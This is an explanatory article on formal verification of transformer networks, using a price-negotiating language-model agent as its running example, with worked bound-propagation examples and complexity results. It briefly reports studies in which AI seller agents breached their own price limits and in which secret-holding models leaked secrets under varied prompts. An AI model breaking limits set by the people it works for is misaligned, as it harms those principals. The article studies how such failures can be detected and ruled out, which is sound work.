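# How far formal verification of transformers has reached, and how far it is from language-model negotiating agents

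## What it means to verify a transformer

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Researchers developed most of its methods on small networks that classify images or control simple physical systems. They began verifying transformers, the family of networks behind today's language models, later. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) says that transformer verification "still remains at a very early stage". Firms are already considering which language model should negotiate their purchases.

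Suppose a language model haggles for a seller by exchanging messages with a buyer, and must never offer a price below 60, its bargaining threshold. A buyer who was certain the model would keep to that threshold would have no reason to hold out for 55. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through, and warns that the ability to make such commitments can also serve extortion and brinkmanship. The seller's word and a good record may give the buyer some confidence, but a proof could give more, provided that it covers every message the buyer might send.

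Language models do break such limits. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), seller agents agreed to prices below their own cost at rates between 0.31% and 7.91%, depending on the model. One model, o4-mini, sometimes made this mistake, but only when the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost.

An obvious remedy is a check outside the model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models in 9,840 negotiations with each other. It deliberately left out the safeguards that firms use, such as rule-based approval and human sign-off, and concluded that weaker models need an automated profit check. If the agent submits its offers as bare numbers, a few lines of ordinary code can refuse anything under 60, and code that short is easy to verify. The model itself remains unverified, though, as does everything it writes in sentences, such as a promise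 of a rebate next month.

### The statement to prove

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the verification problem in one line:

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)).

Here f is the network, a fixed function once training has ended, and x is an input. For the seller's agent, x consists of the seller's instructions and every message so far. X is the set of inputs that the proof covers, and ψ ("psi") is the property, in this case that the reply contains no offer below 60.

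The difficulty of verification depends mostly on the choice of X. X could contain a single conversation, that conversation with one word changed, or every text up to 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). With 50,000 possible tokens, the number of such texts has about 4,700 digits, so nobody can try them all. If the length has no limit, some versions of the question are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them in every case.

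*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) considers properties built from linear inequalities over the network's outputs. "The price is at least 60" has that form when the network outputs the price as a number, but not when an agent writes it in prose. The agent might write "fifty-eight", or "60 less a 5% discount", which comes to 57. Verifying the property then requires a program that reads prices out of text, and the proof has to cover that program too.

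In practice, verifiers check whether some x in X violates ψ. A single conversation in which the agent offers 59 is a counterexample to the property. If the verifier shows that no such x exists, it has proved the property.

A test checks the inputs that somebody ran. A proof covers every input in X, including those that nobody has thought of.

The difference matters even when the test results are excellent. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models each bargain with a simulated counterpart for 1,800 episodes, under a reservation price that the model had to respect. Seven models had no critical violations. The other six had them in 0.06% to 2.06% of episodes, or between one and 37 of the 1,800. This count also includes prices outside the permitted range and invalid moves, so breaches of the reservation price alone may be rarer. If one treats the episodes as independent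 draws, a model with no violations in 1,800 episodes could still, at 95% confidence, have a true violation rate as high as about one in 600. Even that bound doesn't cover a buyer who searches for a phrase that makes the agent fail, because that buyer's messages don't come from the simulator's distribution.

### From text to numbers and back

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer applies the same kind of computation in successive layers, using parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole computation of a GPT-style model, including training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode, and a verifier has to follow each of those steps.

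The network first replaces every token by its embedding, a vector of real numbers, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Inside a layer, the attention step multiplies each token's vector by three parameter matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The attention score of one token for another is the dot product of the first token's query q with the second token's key k, divided by the square root of their length d:

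score = q·k / √d.

In the original model d was 64, so the divisor was 8. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each of a token's scores and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the weighted sum of all the values, so the word "it" can take in information from the noun it stands for. Each layer runs several such attention heads in parallel, eight in the original model.

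A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. In the original model this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer normalisation, applied around these steps, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts.

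The linear maps are the easy part of a transformer to verify. The harder operations multiply or divide quantities that both depend on the input. A query and a key both depend on the input, so their product is not linear in it, and softmax and layer normalisation each divide by a quantity that changes with the input. Some researchers simplify the network to make verification manageable. For example, the standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified use a normalisation that skips the division by the standard deviation.

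### Classifiers and text generators

The same parts can form an encoder or a decoder. An encoder reads a whole text at once, and each token can draw on every other. An encoder used as a classifier outputs a short list of scores, one per class, and might label a buyer's message as an acceptance or a refusal. BERT is the best-known encoder. In a decoder, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the output is each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this decoder-only design as the dominant choice for generative language models, including the GPT, Gemini, LLaMA and Mistral families. Liu and colleagues verify only encoders, as does the earlier work they build on.

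A decoder generates text one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the next token, the software around it picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. A verifier for a classifier has to bound the result of one run, whereas a verifier for the seller's agent has to cover the whole sequence of runs across every reply in the negotiation and account for the buyer's messages between replies.

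Random sampling complicates verification further. In Phuong and Hutter's formulation, the output probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so any token can be sampled. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities, but none reaches zero while the temperature is positive. Taken literally, "never offers below 60" is therefore false of the bare model, because some reply containing "59" has a positive probability. To fix this, the software could always choose the most likely token, which makes the reply a definite function of the conversation. Or ψ could cap the probability of a low offer at, say, one in a million. This is a weaker guarantee, because low offers could still occur over millions of negotiations.

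### Local robustness and what a verifier can answer

Most verification work on classifiers concerns local robustness: the answer must stay the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) states it for an input x₀ with label y₀ as

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is y₀.

The double bars stand for a distance, which in that work is the largest change in any single coordinate. This is a case of the general problem, with a small ball as X and "the label is y₀" as ψ. For text, the ball usually lies in the space of embeddings. Liu and colleagues let the embedding of one chosen word move by up to ε and hold the rest of the sentence fixed. Nearly all the points in such a ball correspond to no word, and the guarantee covers a synonym only if its embedding falls inside the ball.

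To establish the property, a verifier can compute guaranteed limits for each class's score over the whole ball and then compare them. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, explains that the label cannot change if the lower limit for the right class exceeds the upper limit for every other class. For example, if the score for "acceptance" stays between 1.2 and 3.0 and the score for "refusal" stays between −0.5 and 0.9, no input in the ball can turn the acceptance into a refusal.

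A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they can also return "unknown", which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) lists alongside "verified" and "counterexample". A buyer who wants to rely on the threshold needs soundness above all. If the verifier is incomplete, a seller's agent may fail to get its certificate even though it is safe.

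*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which computes with exact numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds at every step in floating-point arithmetic. Even if a verifier is sound for the theoretical network, its proof that the output stays above a limit does not by itself guarantee the same for the deployed network when the output is close to that limit.

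The certified radius is the largest ε for which a verifier has proved local robustness at a given input. Binary search finds it by trying a larger ε after each proof and a smaller one after each failure. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computed such radii for 1,000 images of handwritten digits to a precision of 0.001, which takes ten steps if the search starts from an interval of length one. With a complete verifier, the search converges to the network's true radius (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). With an incomplete verifier, it may stop below the true radius, so a small certified radius can mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier is imprecise.

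### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Bound propagation is the usual way to obtain guaranteed limits. It computes lower and upper bounds layer by layer until they reach the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate its two main variants on an example small enough to do by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let a network compute

y₁ = x₁ + x₂,  y₂ = x₁ − x₂,  z = y₁ + y₂.

Interval bounds keep only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. The sum y₁ and the difference y₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so adding their intervals puts z in [−4, 4].

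That range is correct but twice too wide. y₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs equal 1, and then y₂ is 0. Separate intervals for y₁ and y₂ don't record how the two are related, so they allow a combination that no input produces. Linear bounds keep this relationship by expressing every quantity in terms of the original inputs. Here z = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], the true range.

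Now suppose the agent's price is 63 + z. Intervals put the price between 59 and 67, so the verifier returns "unknown". Linear bounds put it between 61 and 65, which proves that it never falls below the threshold of 60. The agent is the same in both cases, and it can never quote the 59 that the intervals allowed.

This toy network has no nonlinear step, so linear bounds are exact. A ReLU requires a relaxation, which replaces the function with simpler bounds that are certain to contain it. If a ReLU's input z is between −2 and 2, its output is at most (z + 2)/2 and at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. At z = 0, the upper bound is 1, although the true output is 0. If the input range were [−4, 4] instead, the upper bound at z = 0 would be 2. Loose bounds in one layer therefore lead to looser relaxations in the next.

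Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how fast this looseness can grow. To split a verifier's work between two graphics processors, they used intervals for some intermediate bounds, then compared the results with full linear bounds on three networks for handwritten digits. On the shallowest network, 256×2, the two agreed up to rounding. The bounds differed by up to 5.64 on the 256×4 network and by up to 792 on the 256×6. Every bound remained sound, but bounds that are off by hundreds will rarely certify anything.

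*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) propagated linear bounds through the attention step, where those bounds must enclose products of variables as well as functions of one variable.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds leave a question open, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until it has settled them all or runs out of time. A case can cover a smaller region of inputs or fix the sign of one ReLU's input. Either way, the relaxation has less to cover and becomes tighter.

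Suppose the price is 60.5 + ReLU(z) − z/2, with z between −2 and 2 as before. The lower line with slope α = 0 guarantees that ReLU(z) is at least 0, while −z/2 can fall to −1. The guaranteed minimum is therefore 59.5, which is below the threshold, so the verifier splits the problem at z = 0. If z is positive or zero, the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the price is 60.5 + z/2, which is at least 60.5. If z is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the price is 60.5 − z/2, which is above 60.5. The price meets the threshold in both cases, and together they cover every possible z. A better slope would have made the split unnecessary, because α = 1/2 gives a lower bound of 60.5 directly. Current verifiers therefore tune their slopes first and split when that fails.

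Splitting can double the number of cases with each additional ReLU. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, complete verification of challenging properties often remains infeasible within reasonable computing limits. Splitting also does not guarantee completeness, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) pointed out. If a sound bounding method ignores the conditions added by the splits, it can leave some cases undecided even after the verifier has gone through all of them.

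Transformers pose a further obstacle because softmax and the products of queries and keys stay nonlinear, however finely a verifier splits the input region. Splitting therefore reduces the relaxation error but never eliminates it. A plain ReLU network, by contrast, becomes linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, and a verifier can then bound it exactly.

### Four scales for the gap

The networks that verifiers can handle differ from the networks used as negotiating agents on four scales, and progress on one scale does not necessarily bring progress on another.

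A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on an image transformer with about 75,000 parameters, whose weights take up 0.3 megabytes. After ten rounds and 78 cases, the run had used about 1,020 megabytes on each of two processors. Nearly all of that memory held bookkeeping for the bounds. Language models start at hundreds of millions of parameters, and most of those that negotiate are far larger.

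Depth, the number of layers, determines how much relaxation error accumulates. Liu and colleagues verified transformers with one to six layers. Avesani and colleagues estimate that language models have from about a dozen to more than a hundred layers; the OPT family alone ranges from 12 to 96.

Input length is another difficulty. Attention compares each token with every token in the input, so a sentence of 30 tokens produces 900 scores per attention head, and a text of 4,096 tokens produces nearly 17 million. A decoder discards about half of these scores. Avesani and colleagues give 1,024 to 4,096 tokens as typical lengths for training sequences, though some models use much longer ones. A negotiation with a few rounds of messages and a product description can easily reach that length.

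The last scale is the set of inputs covered, the X of the problem statement, and it matters most to the buyer. The narrowest guarantee is the per-prompt guarantee, a proved statement about a model's possible responses to one fixed prompt. Wider guarantees cover small balls around one sentence, then lists of permitted word changes, and finally every conversation that could take place. A per-prompt guarantee for a model with billions of parameters would rank very high on the size scale, but it would no longer apply if the buyer changed one word of the prompt.

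## What complexity theory says about verifying transformers

Complexity theory studies how much work a problem requires as the problem grows, whichever program solves it. Its results on verification therefore apply to future verifiers as well as existing ones.

The best-known result concerns plain ReLU networks without attention. The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex showed that verifying their robustness is NP-complete. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether some input violates the property, and the evidence is that input, which a computer can check by running the network on it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP translates into this one, so a fast method for it would give a fast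 method for all of them, and nobody has found one.

3-SAT gives a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

This equals 0 if all three alternatives fail and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up 100 such terms, one for each clause of a 100-clause puzzle, outputs 100 if and only if the assignment solves the puzzle. The full proof also deals with inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the output can reach 100 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

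Every layer of a transformer contains a ReLU network or something similar, so verifying a transformer involves this difficulty too. Transformers also accept inputs of varying length, which creates a worse difficulty.

### The threshold as a satisfiability question

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any text makes a given encoder accept. They count a text w as accepted by the encoder T if T(w) = 1, and they note that their results stay the same if acceptance means T(w) ≥ c for some rational number c.

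The seller's threshold fits this form. Suppose the agent is an encoder that reads a conversation w and outputs a price in whole cents, so an offer below 60 is at most 59.99. If T(w) is the negative of that price, the question is whether some conversation w gives T(w) ≥ −59.99. If none does, the agent never offers below 60.

### Texts of any length

For one class of encoders, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. These encoders use hard attention, which gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, or splits it equally among tokens that tie for the highest. A small ReLU network can process the scores first. Each token's embedding includes its position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i.

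The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tile types and rules about which types may go side by side and which may go one above the other. The player builds a staircase with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The staircase must start with one given tile and end with another, after any number of rows. The rows can record the successive steps of a computer program, with the rules forcing each row to follow from the one before, so that the final tile can appear only if the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether it has a solution.

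Written out row by row, with one token per tile, a staircase becomes a text. An encoder with four layers can check it:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text.
2. In the third layer, one attention head finds the previous tile, a second finds the next tile, and a third finds the tile in the same column of the following row. If the rows are numbered from 0, that tile stands exactly i + 1 tokens after a tile in row i. ReLU networks then compare the neighbours with the rules.
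3. The fourth layer collects the results at the last token, and the encoder accepts if there was no violation.

The encoder accepts only correct staircases. An algorithm that decided whether the encoder accepts at least one input would therefore solve every tiling puzzle, and so the halting problem too.

The question stays undecidable even when numbers are rounded to "log precision", where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because the construction needs only moderately large numbers. In a text of a million tokens, a position takes 20 bits and the sum of positions about 40.

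The 2024 proof left open the case of softmax, which real transformers use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settled it by showing that an even simpler network, with two softmax attention layers and no information about token positions, is enough for undecidability.

In their proof, the network multiplies by taking averages. When all attention scores are equal, softmax gives every token the same weight, so attention computes a plain average. In a text of N tokens, where x are the letter a and y are the letter b, a first average yields x/N, the share of a's. A ReLU step then keeps this number at every b and puts 0 everywhere else, and a second average yields xy/N². The network can therefore test whether the counts satisfy an equation such as x² = 2y² + 1, which holds for three a's and two b's. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides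 whether any such polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved undecidability even without multiplication, for C-RASP, a small programming language that can only add and compare counts. C-RASP programs correspond to transformers that use fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, and undecidability already holds for programs of depth two.

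Changing the architecture would not avoid the problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that the same question is undecidable for recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a running memory. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves the question undecidable for state space models, a newer alternative to the transformer.

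### Limits on length and precision

A deployed agent reads a limited number of tokens and computes with a fixed number of bits. Either limit makes the question decidable, though still hard.

If texts may have at most n tokens, a verifier could in principle try them all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that for their expressive class of encoders this bounded question is NP-complete when n is written in unary, as a row of n strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete when n is in binary. For problems in NEXPTIME, checking the evidence for a "yes" answer may take exponential time, and the hardest of these problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

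The two results describe the same task but write the length limit differently, which matters because complexity theory measures work relative to the length of the problem statement. A limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 strokes in unary and ten digits in binary. Running the encoder on a text of 1,000 tokens is therefore a modest amount of work relative to the unary statement but an exponential amount relative to the binary one. For an agent with a fixed context length, the unary version is more natural.

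If the arithmetic has a fixed width and the text may have any length, the problem's complexity depends on how the encoder represents positions. When the position code repeats after a fixed number of tokens, the problem is in NEXPTIME for both softmax and hard attention. Fixed-width arithmetic can distinguish only finitely many situations, so a very long accepted text must contain a stretch that one can remove without changing the output. An encoder that accepts any text therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, and a verifier need not check longer ones. With arbitrary position embeddings, the problem remains decidable but is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

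Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found a still higher complexity for transformers in which each attention head picks out exactly one token. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can do it with memory exponential in the transformer's size, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved with that much memory. This holds even at fixed precision.

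The difficulty comes from counters. A small transformer can check that a text lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, by comparing each number with the one before it. With n bits, the shortest acceptable list has 2ⁿ entries. The proof then uses those entries as the columns of a tiling, which makes room for a second counter with 2ⁿ bits. That counter runs through 2^(2ⁿ) values, a number with 309 digits when n = 10.

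An agent built this way could keep to its threshold in every conversation that will ever take place and still break it in one with more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. That violation would not matter to a seller, but a complete verifier for texts of unlimited length must account for it. A cap on length is therefore a sensible part of X. The type of attention also matters. Yang and colleagues proved that if two softmax transformers with fixed precision both inside and outside attention differ at all, they differ on some text of at most exponential length.

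### Agents that write and sample

All these results concern networks that read a text and give one answer. A decoder can also write intermediate steps and read them back. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that softmax transformers with such a "chain of thought" can carry out any computation that a computer can, if the number of steps is unlimited. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such model and prompt, whether the model will eventually offer less than 60, so even a guarantee for a single prompt can be impossible to obtain.

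A limit on the number of steps removes this obstacle. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that if the chain of thought grows only in proportion to the input, hard-attention decoders at log precision can solve only problems solvable in quadratic time. If the agent also always picks the most likely token, one run is enough to check a prompt.

Sampling makes verification even harder. The previous section considered a weaker guarantee, that the probability of a low offer is at most one in a million in every conversation. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) analysed a guarantee of this form for language models that hold secrets. The paper allows any quick test of the output to define a leak, so a test for offers below 60 would also qualify.

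It has been proved that, for models that don't sample, finding a leaking prompt of bounded length is NP-complete and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. One leaking conversation is enough to show a buyer that an agent is unsafe. But unless NP equals co-NP, which few complexity theorists expect, no scheme can give every safe agent a certificate that is both short and quick to check.

With sampling, certification becomes co-NP^PP-complete for any fixed rational limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a bad outcome. The verifier must consider every prompt and establish what fraction of the random outcomes are bad for each one. Establishing that fraction is hard even for a single prompt, because each sampled token affects all the later ones. If the model made only one random draw, at the end, from a table of probabilities it can compute quickly, the verifier could add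 up the bad entries and the problem would drop back to co-NP. An agent that writes whole sentences does not meet this condition, because it samples many tokens in sequence.

Part of this difficulty comes from requiring an exact limit. If every prompt's probability were known to be either clearly above or clearly below one in a million, repeated sampling could determine which was true of any given prompt, with a small chance of error. The verifier would still have to consider every prompt.

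### Verifiers that can only query the model

A buyer usually has no access to the seller's parameters and can only send messages and read the replies. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that any sound verifier limited to such queries needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are possible inputs.

Suppose the agent always gives the same reply to the same text, and a verifier has tried every permitted text except one and seen no offer below 60. Those results would be the same whether the agent offers 60 or 55 in reply to the last text. If it offers 55, a verifier that has already reported that the agent never goes below 60 is wrong. A sound verifier must therefore try the last text too.

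A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens, which is roughly two or three sentences. Trying them all at a trillion queries per second would take more than 10²³⁰ years.

Choosing the queries at random helps only if bad texts are common. Feng and Stiller measured this on two language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. For each secret they built 4,096 prompts from a template with four slots and eight options per slot, and ran them all. Of 48 combinations of secret and model version, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of those 30 combinations. Most of the misses came from 13 combinations in which at most seven prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, an auditor would have to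 try 3,892 of the 4,096 to find it with 95% probability.

For the other 18 combinations, the complete run established that none of the 4,096 prompts leaked. When X is this small, exhaustive testing is a proof, even for a model with 32 billion parameters. But the proof holds only for the way the model was run. Running the prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed the verdict for one of the 48 combinations.

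The query bound does not apply to a verifier that has the parameters. The linear bounds in the previous section covered infinitely many inputs in one calculation because they used the network's formula. The seller, or an auditor the seller trusts with the model, could in principle do the same.

### What the worst case leaves open

Undecidability rules out a single automatic method that is sound and complete for every network in a class, but it doesn't rule out a proof for one particular network. For example, suppose a transformer of any size computes a number z from the conversation, and the agent's price is 60 + ReLU(z). A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so in exact arithmetic the price is at least 60, however long the conversation is. This one-line proof holds even if verification is undecidable for the class the transformer belongs to.

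Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that their theorem does not cover incomplete methods either. Most of the verifiers that researchers have run on transformers are incomplete.

Some structures are also easy to verify completely. Feng and Stiller describe a transformer in which tokens first exchange information only with near neighbours, and a single attention head then averages over the whole text. If the output is a choice between two tokens, that average splits into a separate contribution from each short stretch of text. An algorithm can therefore find the worst text by working through the positions in order, without trying every combination. For a fixed vocabulary, this takes polynomial time if the stretches are at most logarithmically long. Certification is co-NP-complete with two layers that each attend to the whole text, even with one head per layer, and language models have far more such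 layers.

The hard cases are artificial, since nobody trains an agent to check tilings, but training can produce some of the abilities the proofs rely on. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax encoders to classify texts by whether the number of b's was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000. These conditions are far simpler than the systems of equations used in the undecidability proof, and the encoders did not learn them perfectly.

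The usual reply to worst-case results is the success of SAT solvers. SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely run solvers on formulas with millions of variables when they check circuits and software. Such formulas have structure that a solver can exploit. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it records the choices that caused it and never tries that combination again. Neural network verifiers have borrowed this technique. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that NeuralSAT records combinations of ReLU states that cannot occur together and skips every later case that contains one.

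In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the form of reasoning behind these SAT solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with at most one per hole. Solvers can therefore fail on quite small formulas of this kind, though they succeed on huge industrial ones. The number of variables is a poor guide to a formula's difficulty, and the number of parameters may be a poor guide to how hard a transformer is to verify.

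Verifiers for feed-forward networks have made substantial progress despite NP-completeness, somewhat as SAT solvers have. Bergsträßer and colleagues judge that transformers, by contrast, "remain largely out of reach". They propose trying established automated verification techniques on transformers anyway, and looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters. Only experiments can settle whether trained transformers have enough structure for verifiers to exploit, and most experiments so far have used small classifiers.

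## Bounding the products inside attention, and the effect of depth

A ReLU has one input, so a verifier can enclose it between two straight lines. An attention score is a sum of products, each multiplying a query entry by a key entry. If the query entry is fixed at 2, for example, its product with a key entry k is 2k, which is linear and needs no relaxation. When an edit to the text changes both entries, their product is a saddle-shaped surface, and a verifier that uses linear bounds has to enclose it between planes.

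### Four planes around a product

Suppose earlier bounds put q between q₀ and q₁, and k between k₀ and k₁. Over this box of possible values, two planes lie on or above the product qk:

U₁ = k₁q + q₀k − q₀k₁,  U₂ = k₀q + q₁k − q₁k₀.

Two others lie on or below it:

L₁ = k₀q + q₀k − q₀k₀,  L₂ = k₁q + q₁k − q₁k₁.

U₁ is an upper bound on qk because U₁ − qk equals (k₁ − k)(q − q₀), and neither factor can be negative inside the box. The other three differences factorise in the same way.

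Let q lie in [1, 3] and k in [2, 4]. The upper planes for the product qk are 4q + k − 4 and 2q + 3k − 6. At q = 1.5 and k = 3.5, the product is 5.25 and the planes give 5.5 and 7.5. At q = 2.5 and k = 2.5, the product is 6.25 and the planes give 8.5 and 6.5, so neither plane is tighter everywhere. At the centre of the box, where q = 2 and k = 3, the product is 6, but both upper planes give 7 and both lower planes give 5.

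No other plane gives a tighter bound at the centre. The product is 2 at the corner (1, 2) and 12 at the opposite corner (3, 4), so an upper plane must be at least their average, 7, at the centre. The products at the other two corners are 4 and 6, so a lower plane can be at most 5 at the centre.

An attention score sums many products, so an error of 1 in each can add up to a large error. With queries and keys of length 64, as in the original transformer, the errors total 64, or 8 after dividing by √64. In the first layer, all 64 errors do occur together, because the unchanged sentence lies at the centre of every box. Softmax then takes the exponential of the score, and e⁸ is about 3,000, so the verifier has to allow for an exponential about 3,000 times its true value.

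The error at the centre equals half the width of q's range times half the width of k's range. Halving both widths reduces the error on each product to 0.25 and the error on the score to 2, so the exponential is off by a factor of about 7. Doubling them instead raises the error on the score to 32, and the exponential is off by a factor of about 80 trillion. A ReLU's relaxation error only doubles when its input range doubles. Products are therefore easy to bound for very small changes to the input but quickly become unmanageable for larger ones.

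### The first certificates

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* presented the first verifier for transformers in 2020. The verifier bounds every product with U₁ and L₁. The paper proves that no plane above the product has a smaller average gap over the box than U₁, although U₂ has the same average gap. The verifier uses U₁ and L₁ three times in each attention head: for queries times keys, for the division in softmax (treated as multiplication by a reciprocal), and for attention weights times values.

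The order of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are and how long they take to compute. A backward pass starts from the quantity to be bounded and substitutes the bounds of each earlier layer until only the input remains. Positive and negative contributions can cancel along the way, which keeps the bounds tight. In attention, however, every position depends on every other, so the number of matrices to compute grows with the square of the sentence's length. A forward pass writes everything in terms of the changed words alone, which takes less computation but gives looser bounds. The 2020 verifier uses a forward pass through attention and a backward pass through the rest. On a reduced model trained on Yelp reviews, a fully forward calculation certified an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, a fully backward one 0.947 in 140 seconds, and the combination 0.946 in 26 seconds.

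The main experiments used classifiers that label a sentence as positive or negative. The classifiers had one to three layers, four attention heads, vectors of length 256 and feed-forward layers of width 512. The three-layer version had about 1.6 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. The training data were Yelp reviews and SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The verifier was tested on ten correctly classified sentences from each dataset, each with at most 32 tokens. For every position in a sentence, it let only that word's embedding move and searched for the certified radius.

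The paper also reports an upper limit on each radius, found by replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary and taking the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The averages below are straight-line distances between embeddings.

| Layers | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: nearest label-changing word | SST: certified radius | SST: nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
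| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, the certified radius falls from 48% of the upper limit with one layer to 7% with three. Plain interval bounds give far smaller radii on Yelp, averaging 0.00031 with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

The one-layer radii do carry information about the classifier. Across ten Yelp reviews, the words with the smallest radii relative to the length of their embeddings were mostly opinion words such as "terrible", "great" and "best". The largest relative radii mostly belonged to full stops and "the". A sentiment classifier should be sensitive to opinion words but not to full stops or "the".

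### Zonotopes

In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues replaced the pairs of planes with zonotopes in a verifier called DeepT. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared "noise symbols", each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the worked example, q = 2 + e₁ and k = 3 + e₂, so

qk = 6 + 3e₁ + 2e₂ + e₁e₂.

The last term is not linear, but it lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier can replace it with a new symbol e₃ that has the same range. When one change drives both factors, sharing a symbol between them tightens the bound. If k is 3 + e₁ instead, the nonlinear term is e₁², which lies between 0 and 1, so the uncertainty is half as large.

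Each attention score can add a new symbol that every later layer must carry, so the symbols accumulate. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), DeepT reduces the number of symbols to save time and gains precision by using the fact that softmax weights sum to one. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) judge that DeepT is considerably faster than backward propagation but does not certify more.

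### Planes that adapt to the property

The 2020 planes minimise the average gap over the box. Huang and colleagues point out that this is the wrong target, because a proof of robustness succeeds or fails at the input where the classifier comes closest to changing its answer. Nobody knows that input in advance, so they give each plane an adjustable parameter and use gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to search for the settings that give the strongest robustness guarantee.

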